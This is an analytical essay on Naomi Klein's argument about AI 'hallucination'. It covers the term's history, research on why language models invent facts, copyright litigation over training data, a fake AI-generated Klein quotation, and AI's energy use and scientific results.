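# Naomi Klein's argument that AI's makers, not their machines, are hallucinating

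## The essay, its author and the dispute over the word "hallucination"

Naomi Klein is a Canadian journalist and author, and Professor of Climate Justice at the University of British Columbia. On 8 May 2023 the Guardian published her essay *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are*. It attacks the companies behind generative AI, which produces text, images or other media after training on very large collections of human work. People in the field use "hallucination" to mean a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Klein instead applies the word to the promises of the executives who sell these systems.

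The essay came a little over five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public. Competitors were rushing out their own flawed products. Google's Bard wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, a case included in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an interviewer that nobody in the field had yet solved the hallucination problem. Klein quoted him and agreed, but asked why anyone should call such errors hallucinations at all.

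Her earlier books explain much of her approach. *No Logo* (1999) contrasted the glamour of global brands with the badly paid work behind their products. *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) argued that governments and companies use crises to push through free-market policies that people would otherwise resist, and *This Changes Everything* (2014) blamed the same economic order for the failure to stop climate change. In the AI essay, Klein again looks for the labour behind the product and for what its owners can take while everyone else is still catching up. *Doppelganger* followed in September 2023. It begins with the many people who mistake Klein for Naomi Wolf, a feminist author who moved to the conspiratorial right, and goes on to study a "mirror world" in which worries about real things become fantasies about imaginary ones. Doctorow (2023), in *Naomi Klein's "Doppelganger"*, counts chatbots among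 the mirrors, as imitations of experts. Klein had already used the image in the AI essay, complaining of software that makes "doppelganger versions" of living artists' work.

The argument of the essay has five steps.

1. The word "hallucination" lends machines a mind. Klein asks why the industry does not say "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". Her answer, which Romero (2023) quotes in *AI's Greatest Lie*, is that the word feeds the sector's "most cherished mythology", the belief that engineers are well on the way to humanlike and then superhuman intelligence.
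2. The makers are the ones who see what is not there. Murrell (2023), in *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote*, lists four visions that Klein attacks: AI will solve the climate crisis, it will help governments decide wisely, the technology giants will not break the world, and machines will take over the drudgery.
3. These promises cover a theft, in which the richest companies seize human knowledge in digital form and wall it off inside their own products.
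4. Under the present economy, which rewards the extraction of wealth, the tools will dispossess people.
5. A society that put human welfare and the planet first could use the same tools well.

The last three steps depend on facts about law, energy and work. The first two are about a word and a state of mind.

### An inherited word

Klein writes that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI have "settled on" the term, which was already in use in computing. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces it to 1982, when a work on text processing applied it to a program's complete misreadings that came with no sign of error. In image processing the word had a more positive sense. A 1985 system used "hallucinations" as a helpful intermediate step, and by 2000 computer vision researchers were "hallucinating" faces by adding plausible pixels to a blurred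 picture to make it more useful. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) found that the word later took on a negative sense, as vision researchers began to use it for objects that a system reported but the picture did not contain.

Machine translation researchers gave the word roughly the meaning it now has for chatbots. In 2017 they complained of neural translation systems that produced fluent text unrelated to the source. Researchers working on automatic summaries then broadened the term. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a summary contains a hallucination if it includes anything the source document does not support, even if it is true.

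This history weakens Klein's account of the motive much more than her account of the effect. Engineers had used the word for years, so a company's use of it can be explained without a mythology. But Maleki and colleagues, who screened 3,753 records and extracted 333 definitions, found hardly any from outside computer science before ChatGPT appeared. The press articles they looked at consisted mainly of interviews with the heads of big technology companies. The executives did not coin the term, but they did a good deal to bring it to the public, and "settled on" may be a fair description of that.

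LaCroix and colleagues use the term "glosslighting" for using a technical term to call up its familiar meaning while keeping a narrow definition to retreat to. One of their examples is a headline in which the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer, claims that models hallucinate less than humans. The comparison has force only if people and models are doing the same kind of thing. By their definition, a speaker can glosslight without intending to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the ambiguity. They also note that attitudes to hallucination have changed while the word has stayed the same. The 1982 work suggested that the program would do better to return no analysis at all, whereas companies now tend to present hallucinations as exceptions they can fix.

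That is about the best version of step 1, but it is still incomplete, because LaCroix and colleagues argue from examples and the philosophy of language and did not test what readers infer from the word. We can only guess how much "hallucination" adds to the public's belief in machine minds beyond the effect of chatbots that talk in the first person. Klein might have found "artificial intelligence" itself easier to criticize. John McCarthy coined that phrase in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

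### Why models invent facts

Klein's own alternatives, "glitches" and "junk", suggest a breakdown. The best available explanation of these errors describes something else.

A language model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are probable, then produces probable strings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one such model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

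Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, locate the first cause in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. Some knowledge has a pattern, such as spelling, and a model can pick it up. A stranger's birthday has none. To make this exact, they compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, and prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

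error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly produce, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. δ is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is also tiny for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If nothing in the text separates right dates from wrong ones, the sorter's misclassification rate is about one half, and the formula puts the error rate close to 1. A related result covers rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Both results would hold even if the training text contained no mistakes, though in practice it does contain some.

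Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, so the model scores better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" scores better. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes a guess worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

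The model invented the birthday because its developers rewarded guessing, so the error is not a glitch, at least not in the sense of a part that failed. If anything, this explanation is less comfortable for the industry than Klein's wording, since people choose scoring rules and can change them.

Some have begun to change it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a knowledge benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In late 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When that model did not give the right answer, it declined or answered only in part 96% of the time. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of the questions right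 but dropped to third place, with a net score of 46, once errors counted against it. Those two figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. On an earlier version of the test, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Pichai's 2023 remark still holds, though the spread between models suggests that developers have a lot of control over the problem.

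### Confabulation, bullshit, or plain error

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in their paper's title but concede near the start that hallucination in this sense "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Psychiatrists object to the word for that reason and, as Maleki and colleagues report, because they think the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia by tying a machine's defects to their illness. The same complaint seems to apply to Klein, who uses the symptom as an insult.

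Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive, often after a brain injury or in dementia. The word doesn't suggest that the model perceives anything, and it captures the way a model reconstructs an answer from patterns. They admit that fewer people know it. The US standards agency, NIST, lists "confabulation" as a risk in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and notes the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human traits to software. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, such as the name of a drug's target that changes between attempts under identical instructions. This usefully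 separates guessing from the consistent repetition of an error in the training data, since "hallucination" can refer to either.

Another proposed replacement is "bullshit", which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow suggested in a 2024 article. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes. Frankfurt's bullshitter need not misrepresent the facts or his own beliefs, as a liar does, but he hides what he is up to. Hicks and his co-authors stress indifference to truth: the software produces text that looks like a claim about the world, with no concern for accuracy. This fits the birthday case fairly well. But Frankfurt's bullshitter has intentions, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) repeat in *Correction*, a note to the article, that they are not confident chatbots have any. The philosophers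 Gunkel and Coghlan have replied that "bullshit" is as anthropomorphic as the word it should replace. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* extends the objection to all three terms, since each presumes perception, belief or agency.

Klein is right that neutral words were available, since "false statement" or "error" would avoid the trouble. But the dispute over alternatives counts against her. Critics with no product to sell, some of them openly hostile to the industry, looked for a better name and proposed another word for a human failing. People may describe talking machines in human terms whether or not anybody profits from it.

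### Deluded or deceiving?

The earliest written responses mostly took Klein's side. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, admired how she turned the industry's metaphor against it, and admitted that he had used such humanlike terms himself. He left readers to judge her politics and pressed the point about language, calling "artificial intelligence" an inaccurate name that succeeded because it is inaccurate. Murrell endorsed the charge of theft. The June 2023 blog post *tech ceos are hallucinating* agreed that AI's proponents were the ones hallucinating and asked what concrete benefit most new technology brings.

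The essay gives conflicting accounts of whether the executives believe their own claims, which this reception overlooked. The line under Klein's headline describes them as "kidding themselves", and the text describes them as "in the grips of wild hallucinations", both of which imply that they are sincere. Klein then calls the same visions "powerful and enticing cover stories" for a theft, and people who invent a cover story normally know what it hides. She offers this second idea as "one hypothesis", which softens the conflict but doesn't remove it.

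Step 2 is the only step that needs sincere belief, and only if its verb is read literally. It also needs the promises to be unfounded, and knowing what anyone believes can't settle that. Step 3, on its most natural reading, needs deceit. It can hold without deceit if "cover" describes the promises' effect rather than the speakers' intent, because talk of curing disease can draw attention away from the copying of books even when the speaker is sincere. LaCroix and colleagues' notion of strategy without intent fits this reading, as does Frankfurt's notion of indifference to truth, since an executive may never have asked himself whether the forecast is true. If the taking was wrongful, it was wrongful regardless of what the companies believed about the climate.

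Steps 1, 4 and 5 depend on neither. People's reasons for using the word "hallucination" don't affect whether it misleads, and whether workers lose out depends on who owns the tools and who has bargaining power.

On the evidence, indifference or self-serving belief looks more plausible than a plot. LaCroix and colleagues find it hard to tell whether some leading researchers believe their own humanlike descriptions, and they observe that venture capital rewards evocative language. If so, an executive who gains from a bold forecast and loses little when it fails is in much the same position as a model that scores 1 for a lucky guess and loses nothing for a wrong one. Klein has since leaned towards thinking the belief is sincere. Introducing her 2026 book *End Times Fascism* on her website, she describes a large part of the elite as "gripped by" apocalyptic mania. The choice between these readings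 matters most for deciding how to respond to the promises. Evidence might persuade a sincere believer, while deception calls for disclosure and the courts. Neither is likely to do much against indifference unless the people making the promises also lose something when they fail.

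## The charge that AI companies took creative work without consent

The accusation of theft, the third step in Klein's argument, is the centre of the essay. In a passage reproduced by the New Zealand group Tuesday Club, she describes companies including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon as "unilaterally seizing the sum total of human knowledge" and suggests that this "may turn out to be" the "largest and most consequential theft" in history. In June 2023 the French weekly Courrier international reprinted the essay as *Les IA organisent le plus grand pillage de l'histoire de l'humanité*, or "AIs are organising the greatest plunder in human history". That headline omits her "may" and presents the machines as the agents, a role Klein had denied them.

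The charge has four parts: the companies did not ask, they did not pay, they own what they made from the material, and they sell it in competition with the people who produced the originals. A licence would deal with consent and payment but not ownership or competition, and a free public model trained on the same books would still compete with their authors. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, gives the most concrete account of the competition. It says that the platforms sell access mostly to the brands, studios and agencies that used to pay for human work, at a fraction of the old price.

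Klein also supported an open letter that makes much the same accusation on behalf of illustrators. The artist and writer Molly Crabapple and Marisa Mazria Katz, who directs the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting, issued it on 2 May 2023, six days before Klein's essay appeared. Artnet News counted nearly 1,000 signatures. ArtDependence's *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing* (2023) reproduces the full text, which calls the training of image generators "the greatest art heist in history". Crabapple and Katz argued that no illustrator can work as fast or as cheaply as these generators, so only a tiny elite would stay in business, selling their work as a luxury. They asked publishers, editors and union leaders to pledge not to replace human-made art with generated images. This demand is narrower than anything in Klein's essay, but it could be met without waiting for a court ruling.

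### From a book to a model

According to IP Update, Anthropic bought printed books, removed the bindings, scanned each page and stored the scans as searchable files. It also downloaded more than seven million copyrighted books from pirate websites. It wanted a central library of "all the books in the world".

To train a language model, software cuts text into short pieces, and the model guesses each piece from the ones before it. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right piece becomes slightly more probable next time. A typical image generator learns to estimate the random noise added to captioned pictures. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's words. Both kinds of training produce a set of weights rather than a folder of pages or pictures, but the weights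 can still retain some passages almost word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data. Meta gave its Llama models extra training to stop them from reciting such text, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025).

A company that downloads or scans a work makes a copy of it. It is harder to say whether the model's weights amount to a further copy.

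The novelist Robin Sloan points out that a model trained on all of Shakespeare would be only a brittle imitator. Models have gained notable abilities only by training on something close to the entire internet, probably including some pirated material. This makes "the sum total of human knowledge" less of an exaggeration. What was taken is also hard to price, since leaving out any single novel would hardly change the model.

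### Acting before the law

The word "unilaterally" recalls a sequence in *The Shock Doctrine*. Companies act before legislators and judges can respond, make themselves hard to do without, and then seek legal approval for what they have done.

The record fits this charge fairly well. Meta first tried to license books from publishers, Publishers Weekly reports, but it obtained no licences and trained on books from "shadow libraries", online collections of pirated works. In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI work, told CNBC that anyone may copy what is on the open web. He called such material "freeware", TechSpot reports, and said a "social contract" had allowed this since the 1990s. Microsoft later promised that its MAI models used only clean and commercially licensed data, yet the company's own technical paper listed Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, according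 to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*. The first US rulings on generative AI training came in June 2025, about two and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT.

Competing companies can leave the courts with an accomplished fact without planning to. In the opening of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the Northern District of California judge described companies that were racing one another and "unable to resist the temptation" to use protected works.

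### What the courts have decided

Fair use is the US legal doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative" (gives the material a new purpose or character); the nature of the work; how much of the work the user copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

Two judges of the same California court applied this test in June 2025. On 23 June William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. In his summary, reproduced by Sookman (2025), he also found it fair to scan purchased books, because Anthropic merely replaced its paper copies with more convenient ones, but he held that the company had no right to fill its library with pirated copies. On 25 June Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors in Kadrey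 v. Meta, but disagreed with Alsup about the effect on the market. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing books but does not violate copyright. Chhabria rejected the analogy, as Ballard Spahr (2025) notes, because he thought generative AI could reduce human authors' sales by flooding the market with endless new works, none of them copies. Famous writers might not suffer, but this could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

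Meta won because the plaintiffs had never raised this theory and offered no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria added that training on protected works would probably be illegal in most cases, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) classes as dicta, meaning it isn't binding. Rights holders sided with him on this point. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accuses Alsup of glossing over market harm. Dilution is the closest a US court has come to Klein's complaint about competition, but so far no plaintiff has supported the theory with data.

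Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement list contained about 482,000 books, which works out as follows:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,100 per book

Lawyers' fees come out of that, and authors often have to share the rest with their publishers. Divided among all seven million downloaded files, the full sum would come to about $214 each. The list of books is much shorter than the list of files because it leaves out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time. The money settles past claims over pirated copies of the listed books, but it does not buy a licence for future training or settle claims about the models' output. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one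 copy of each book and scans it owes the author nothing more. The largest payment so far was therefore for how Anthropic got the books, while Klein objects mainly to what companies do with them.

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, though the case did not involve generative AI. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, borrowing questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors place above court opinions. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the use of 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", since ROSS had copied a competitor's material for a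 very similar purpose and advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw. She also distinguished ROSS's software from generative AI. The software created no new expression and only returned passages from existing court opinions, whereas a chatbot writes new text, which is a large part of the argument that training it is transformative.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to spread. This view has some merit because headnotes are relatively uncreative, as Jahner (2026) noted before the hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, and copyright usually protects such material less than it protects novels. But ROSS also competed more directly with Thomson Reuters than a chatbot does with a novelist. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters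 v. ROSS*, objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that wording gets no protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The ROSS case is an awkward victory for Klein's argument because copyright protected a very large company from a small one, which has since closed. Thomson Reuters had built a private service on top of public court opinions and trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes. ROSS also acted before the law was settled, but this didn't help it, perhaps because nobody had come to depend on it.

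Officials and judges elsewhere have not agreed on an answer. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training is not "categorically fair use". Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Defense Hurt by Microsoft's Own Theft Quote*, adds that the Office thought training might be "prima facie infringement", meaning unlawful unless a defence such as fair use applies. The Office's report does not bind the courts. In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model contains copies. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model is not an infringing copy, because it does not store the pictures it learned from. A week later, in GEMA v. OpenAI, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that text memorised in the weights is a reproduction. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich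 judges had seen the chatbot return the lyrics in answer to simple prompts, while Getty had dropped its claims about training and output before the trial ended.

The largest American dispute was still open in late 2026. The New York Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis are among the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In September the court unsealed their 92-page brief. *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (Constantin, 2026) describes it in detail. The brief quotes Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, who called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Klein uses a very similar phrase, but Hecht is a research scientist who does not run the company, and the plaintiffs picked the quotation. Microsoft's own figures, which may matter more, show that its Copilot assistant cut click-throughs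 to news sites by up to 94%. A company document also warns of a "doom loop" in which the product ruins the suppliers it depends on. This is the sort of market evidence Chhabria found missing, though the publishers still have to connect the lost clicks to training.

### The strongest replies

Every novelist has read other novelists without asking permission, and copyright has never covered facts, ideas or style. If a model takes from a book only the patterns in which words occur together, it takes nothing the author owns. Khan (2025) denies in the title of *Grand Theft AI?* that ChatGPT is a pirate, and even Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative. He described a model as ingesting text "to learn statistical patterns", as quoted by PPC Land.

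The argument that a model learns from books as a student does is a good legal defence of training. It doesn't excuse piracy, since a student who steals a textbook to learn from it has still stolen it, and it doesn't cover any passage the model can reproduce. It also leaves the moral charge of enclosure largely unanswered, because Klein's complaint is about who owns the result, and a well-read student does not become a product that one company can copy without limit and rent out.

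Making companies pay for licences might concentrate that ownership further. At the settlement's rate, seven million books would cost about $22 billion, which Google could afford but a university could not. Ordinary licences would cost far less than damages for piracy, but a company with a large legal department would still have an advantage in finding and bargaining with millions of owners. Much of the money might also never reach writers, because, as Seth's Blog's *Kinds of stealing* (2025) argues, corporations get most of the benefits of copyright. *Intellectual Property Won't Stop AI* makes a more radical case, using the mechanisation of weaving as an example. If the factory owners had paid weavers a lump sum for their knowledge, that generation would have been slightly better off but would still have sunk into poverty. Developers could likewise ruin everyone while paying only some people,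 because a model trained on the work of those who agree can undercut those who refuse.

These are objections to copyright as a remedy, and someone who accepts them can still agree with Klein that it was wrong to take creative work without consent. Unpublished's *My Book Was Stolen by an AI Company* takes roughly this position, arguing that authors are not special victims and should stop thinking of art as somebody's property.

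A more damaging reply disputes that training is enclosure, which means turning something held in common into private property. When English landowners fenced a common, the villagers lost the use of it, whereas a book is still available after a model has trained on it. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) concedes that AI companies do not seize an existing resource but deploy a new one, the trained models and the infrastructure to run them. Not all of the models are fenced off either, since anyone can download the weights of Llama. The paper still predicts an unprecedented enclosure of science. More plausibly, the commons would shrink without being fenced, because people would stop adding to sources that readers no longer visited or paid for. Microsoft's "doom loop" describes this for news. For books the evidence is thinner, so "seizing" looks too strong, and "enclosure"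 is better read as a forecast than as a description of what had already happened in 2023.

In September 2023 Creative Commons published a letter to Congress from more than 70 artists who use generative AI and say it makes art accessible to more people. Their experience counts against the claim that the tools only harm artists, but they can't consent on behalf of other artists. Executives at some of the accused companies have begun to make the same complaint as the artists who object. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was warning businesses that AI labs were stealing their know-how, and that Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, agreed. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's "freeware" claim, unless consent matters only for material that companies keep behind a password.

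### The fabricated quotation

On 30 July 2026 Amy Goodman, the host of the American news programme Democracy Now!, read out a viral quotation in which Klein appeared to rebuke Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. After the show her team learned that AI had generated both the quotation and the Altman remark it answered. Both came from a graphic with an AI-generated picture of Klein and Altman. Goodman corrected the error on air with Klein as her guest, and the transcript is in Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026).

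The false Klein tells Altman that he "ingested the entire written output of human civilization" without consent, compensation or credit. She says the main commercial use of his system is to eliminate the jobs of the people whose work it consumed. She accuses him of strip-mining human creativity and "selling it back at a markup" while calling the theft "training data".

Most of the fake graphic is close enough to Klein's essay to pass, but it differs on points where she is careful. She offered the theft as "one hypothesis" about what "may turn out to be" the case, while the graphic presents it as certain. She accused a group of very rich companies, while the graphic shows an individual villain. She picked apart the word "hallucination", not "training data". The graphic also keeps the resale of knowledge but leaves out the walling-off, which is the most distinctive part of her charge.

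Klein told Goodman that when she first saw the false quotation she thought she had said it, "because I have said things very similar", and that it had fooled many of her closest friends. It had "mixed and matched" real statements. She did not think it was malicious, and saw it as a case of companies "creating digital doppelgangers of us, trying to monetize our identities". She was more worried about the feedback loop. When she searched for "theft tech", a phrase of her co-author Astra Taylor's that she had also used, Google's Gemini led her back to AI-generated sources for the false quotation. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis has a worse problem with impersonation, with whole YouTube channels showing a man who looks and sounds like him commenting on the news.

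Such fakes can hurt the critics they seem to help. Joshi (2026), in *How to breathe air when we’re drowning in big tech’s slop*, describes a fake quotation attributed to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that people used to attack the industry. He argues that it strengthens the belief that worries about data centres' water use are also fake.

Klein proposes a law that would force companies to label AI-generated work. A label would have to stay attached through every screenshot and repost, and it would have been lost when the text was read aloud. Copyright helps her even less, because it protects the words an author wrote, and Klein did not write this text.

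## The promised benefits: climate, science, government and work

Klein treats the industry's promises as cover for a theft, but the promises could still be true. Her claim that the benefits are illusory could mean that AI can't do what its makers say, or that it can do much of it but most people won't see the gains while a few very rich companies own the tools.

The essay mostly supports the ownership reading. *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* paraphrases Klein as granting that, under a better economic order, AI could help end poverty, eliminate disease and reverse climate change, which implies that she doesn't consider it useless. At other times she leans towards the technical reading, as when she said in 2026 that governments were buying "faulty tech".

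Three of the four visions Klein attacks concern climate, government and drudgery, and the promise to cure disease belongs with them. The fourth, that the technology giants will not break the world, concerns their power more than their products.

### Climate

Klein argues that the climate promise gets the problem wrong. A passage in *Links #3* (2023) criticizes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for reasoning as if the world had failed on climate through "a deficit of smarts". Klein answers that experts have told governments for decades to cut emissions, leave carbon in the ground and tackle the overconsumption of the rich. *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* (2023), a blogger's summary, reports her view that governments have delayed because these steps would challenge an economy that depends on extracting resources and consuming goods. If so, the obstacle is a lack of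 political will, which a more intelligent machine wouldn't fix.

This is a good argument against waiting for AI, but a weaker one against the claim that AI can help, because technology also changes what governments are willing to do. Klein gave an example herself in February 2026, when she told the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, that fossil fuel companies had been panicking because solar power was cheaper than gas for the first time. Engineers and subsidies brought the price of solar down over decades, and the lower price probably did more to change energy policy than another report on emissions would have.

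Most of the interview is about energy use. Klein described an "arms race" among countries and companies, governed only by "compute", or raw computing power. The competitors all gather the same data and build near-identical clusters of data centres, which she called "the most unimaginably wasteful use of resources". Some of these companies had made climate promises, and she acknowledged Amazon's large investments in renewables. But she saw no way for them to keep their promises and stay in the race.

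Klein's "three-legged stool" consists of tech, fossil fuels and the state. Tech companies need power, fossil fuel companies need a new market, and the state, including its police and armed forces, buys the products. Klein said Donald Trump could repeal climate rules but couldn't create customers for gas, which AI has done for him. She also said that Canada built facilities for liquefied natural gas, found Asia less keen to buy it than expected, and began to talk about using it for data centres. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has ties to both the state and the fossil fuel industry. In November Stuart (2026) reported, in *AI Needed to Produce More Gas to Power More AI*, that Cohere had $1.6 billion of government investment and was pitching its services to oil and gas producers.

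By September Klein was calling the arrangement "Fossil Tech". She republished an excerpt from *End Times Fascism* in her newsletter under the title *Big Tech and Big Oil have fused – Call it Fossil Tech* (Klein, 2026). The book adds a political bargain to the economic argument. In a chapter quoted by Scott (2026), in *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, Klein and Taylor describe how the investor Peter Thiel and his protégé JD Vance helped bring Trump and the technology industry together. Part of the appeal was that deregulated AI and cryptocurrency would burn "unfathomable amounts of gas and coal", benefiting the fossil fuel industry, which helped fund Trump's campaign. A bargain is harder to prove than the stool metaphor, which requires only that three interests coincide.

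There is plenty of evidence that they coincide in the United States. The Nation (2025) reported that the utility Entergy was building gas plants, that Elon Musk's xAI had run dozens of gas turbines in Memphis without permits, and that OpenAI was planning ten data centres in Texas, each of which could use more power than New Hampshire. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) adds that utilities are building gas plants for demand that may never arrive, and that the money could have been spent on replacing fossil fuels.

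Global figures give less support to Klein's claim that AI has thrown fossil fuels a "lifeline". Solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, more than any other source, and gas came second, according to *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged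 in 2025*. Data centres' demand rose even though the energy needed for a single AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, as Enlit reports. People are using AI more, and for tasks that need more energy, such as video and long-running agents.

The effect on the climate is smaller than such growth rates suggest. Suppose that efficient gas plants, which emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, supplied every bit of the projected increase:

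(1,000 − 485) million MWh × 0.4 tonnes per MWh ≈ 206 million tonnes a year

That is well under 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, which are somewhat below 60 billion tonnes a year. Existing data centres also account for less than 1%, according to Changemakr's *Dangerous consequences*. Klein says Sam Altman would "accelerate the climate crisis" for the sake of a utopia, a phrase quoted in The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026). She is right that AI adds to emissions, but the phrase doesn't convey how much.

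The main published estimate of the emissions AI could save is much larger. In *Green and intelligent*, Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025) looked at three sectors that together produce nearly half of global emissions. They estimated that by 2035 AI could cut 1.8 billion tonnes a year from electricity generation, mainly by getting more electricity from wind and solar farms; 0.9 to 3.0 billion from meat and dairy, by making plant-based and other substitutes more appealing; and 0.5 to 0.6 billion from cars. The total is 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion emitted by data centres and AI. Even with the lowest saving and the highest emissions from AI and data centres, the net reduction would be 1.6 billion tonnes a year.

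These are estimates of potential, and they assume that people adopt the technology. The largest uncertain item depends on how many people give up meat, which AI can't determine. Stern and colleagues say that markets won't deliver the savings without active governments, which requires the political will Klein says is missing. Uptake has been poor so far. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the IEA's finding that energy companies are struggling to adopt such tools while technology firms spend billions on data centres. The estimate also leaves out oil and gas production, where customers like Cohere's may use AI to extract more.

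The technical reading fails for climate because AI can help cut emissions, but the ownership reading holds up fairly well because the companies building AI have little reason to put that first. Klein told the AI Now Institute that she saw good uses in medical research, in running renewables more efficiently and in reviving dying languages, and that they depend on "smaller, more curated, more cared-for data sets". Most of the savings in Stern's estimate don't obviously need a chatbot that uses as much power as a city.

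### Science and medicine

The technical reading of Klein's argument has held up worst in science. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line.

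These results are hard to reconcile with Klein's picture of the technology. In the AI Now interview, she contrasted human conversation with a "sycophant machine" that regurgitates what other people have already said, but nobody had previously said how to prove local smoothing. The results also count against her preference for small, curated systems, since the proofs came from large general models, the products of the arms race she condemns.

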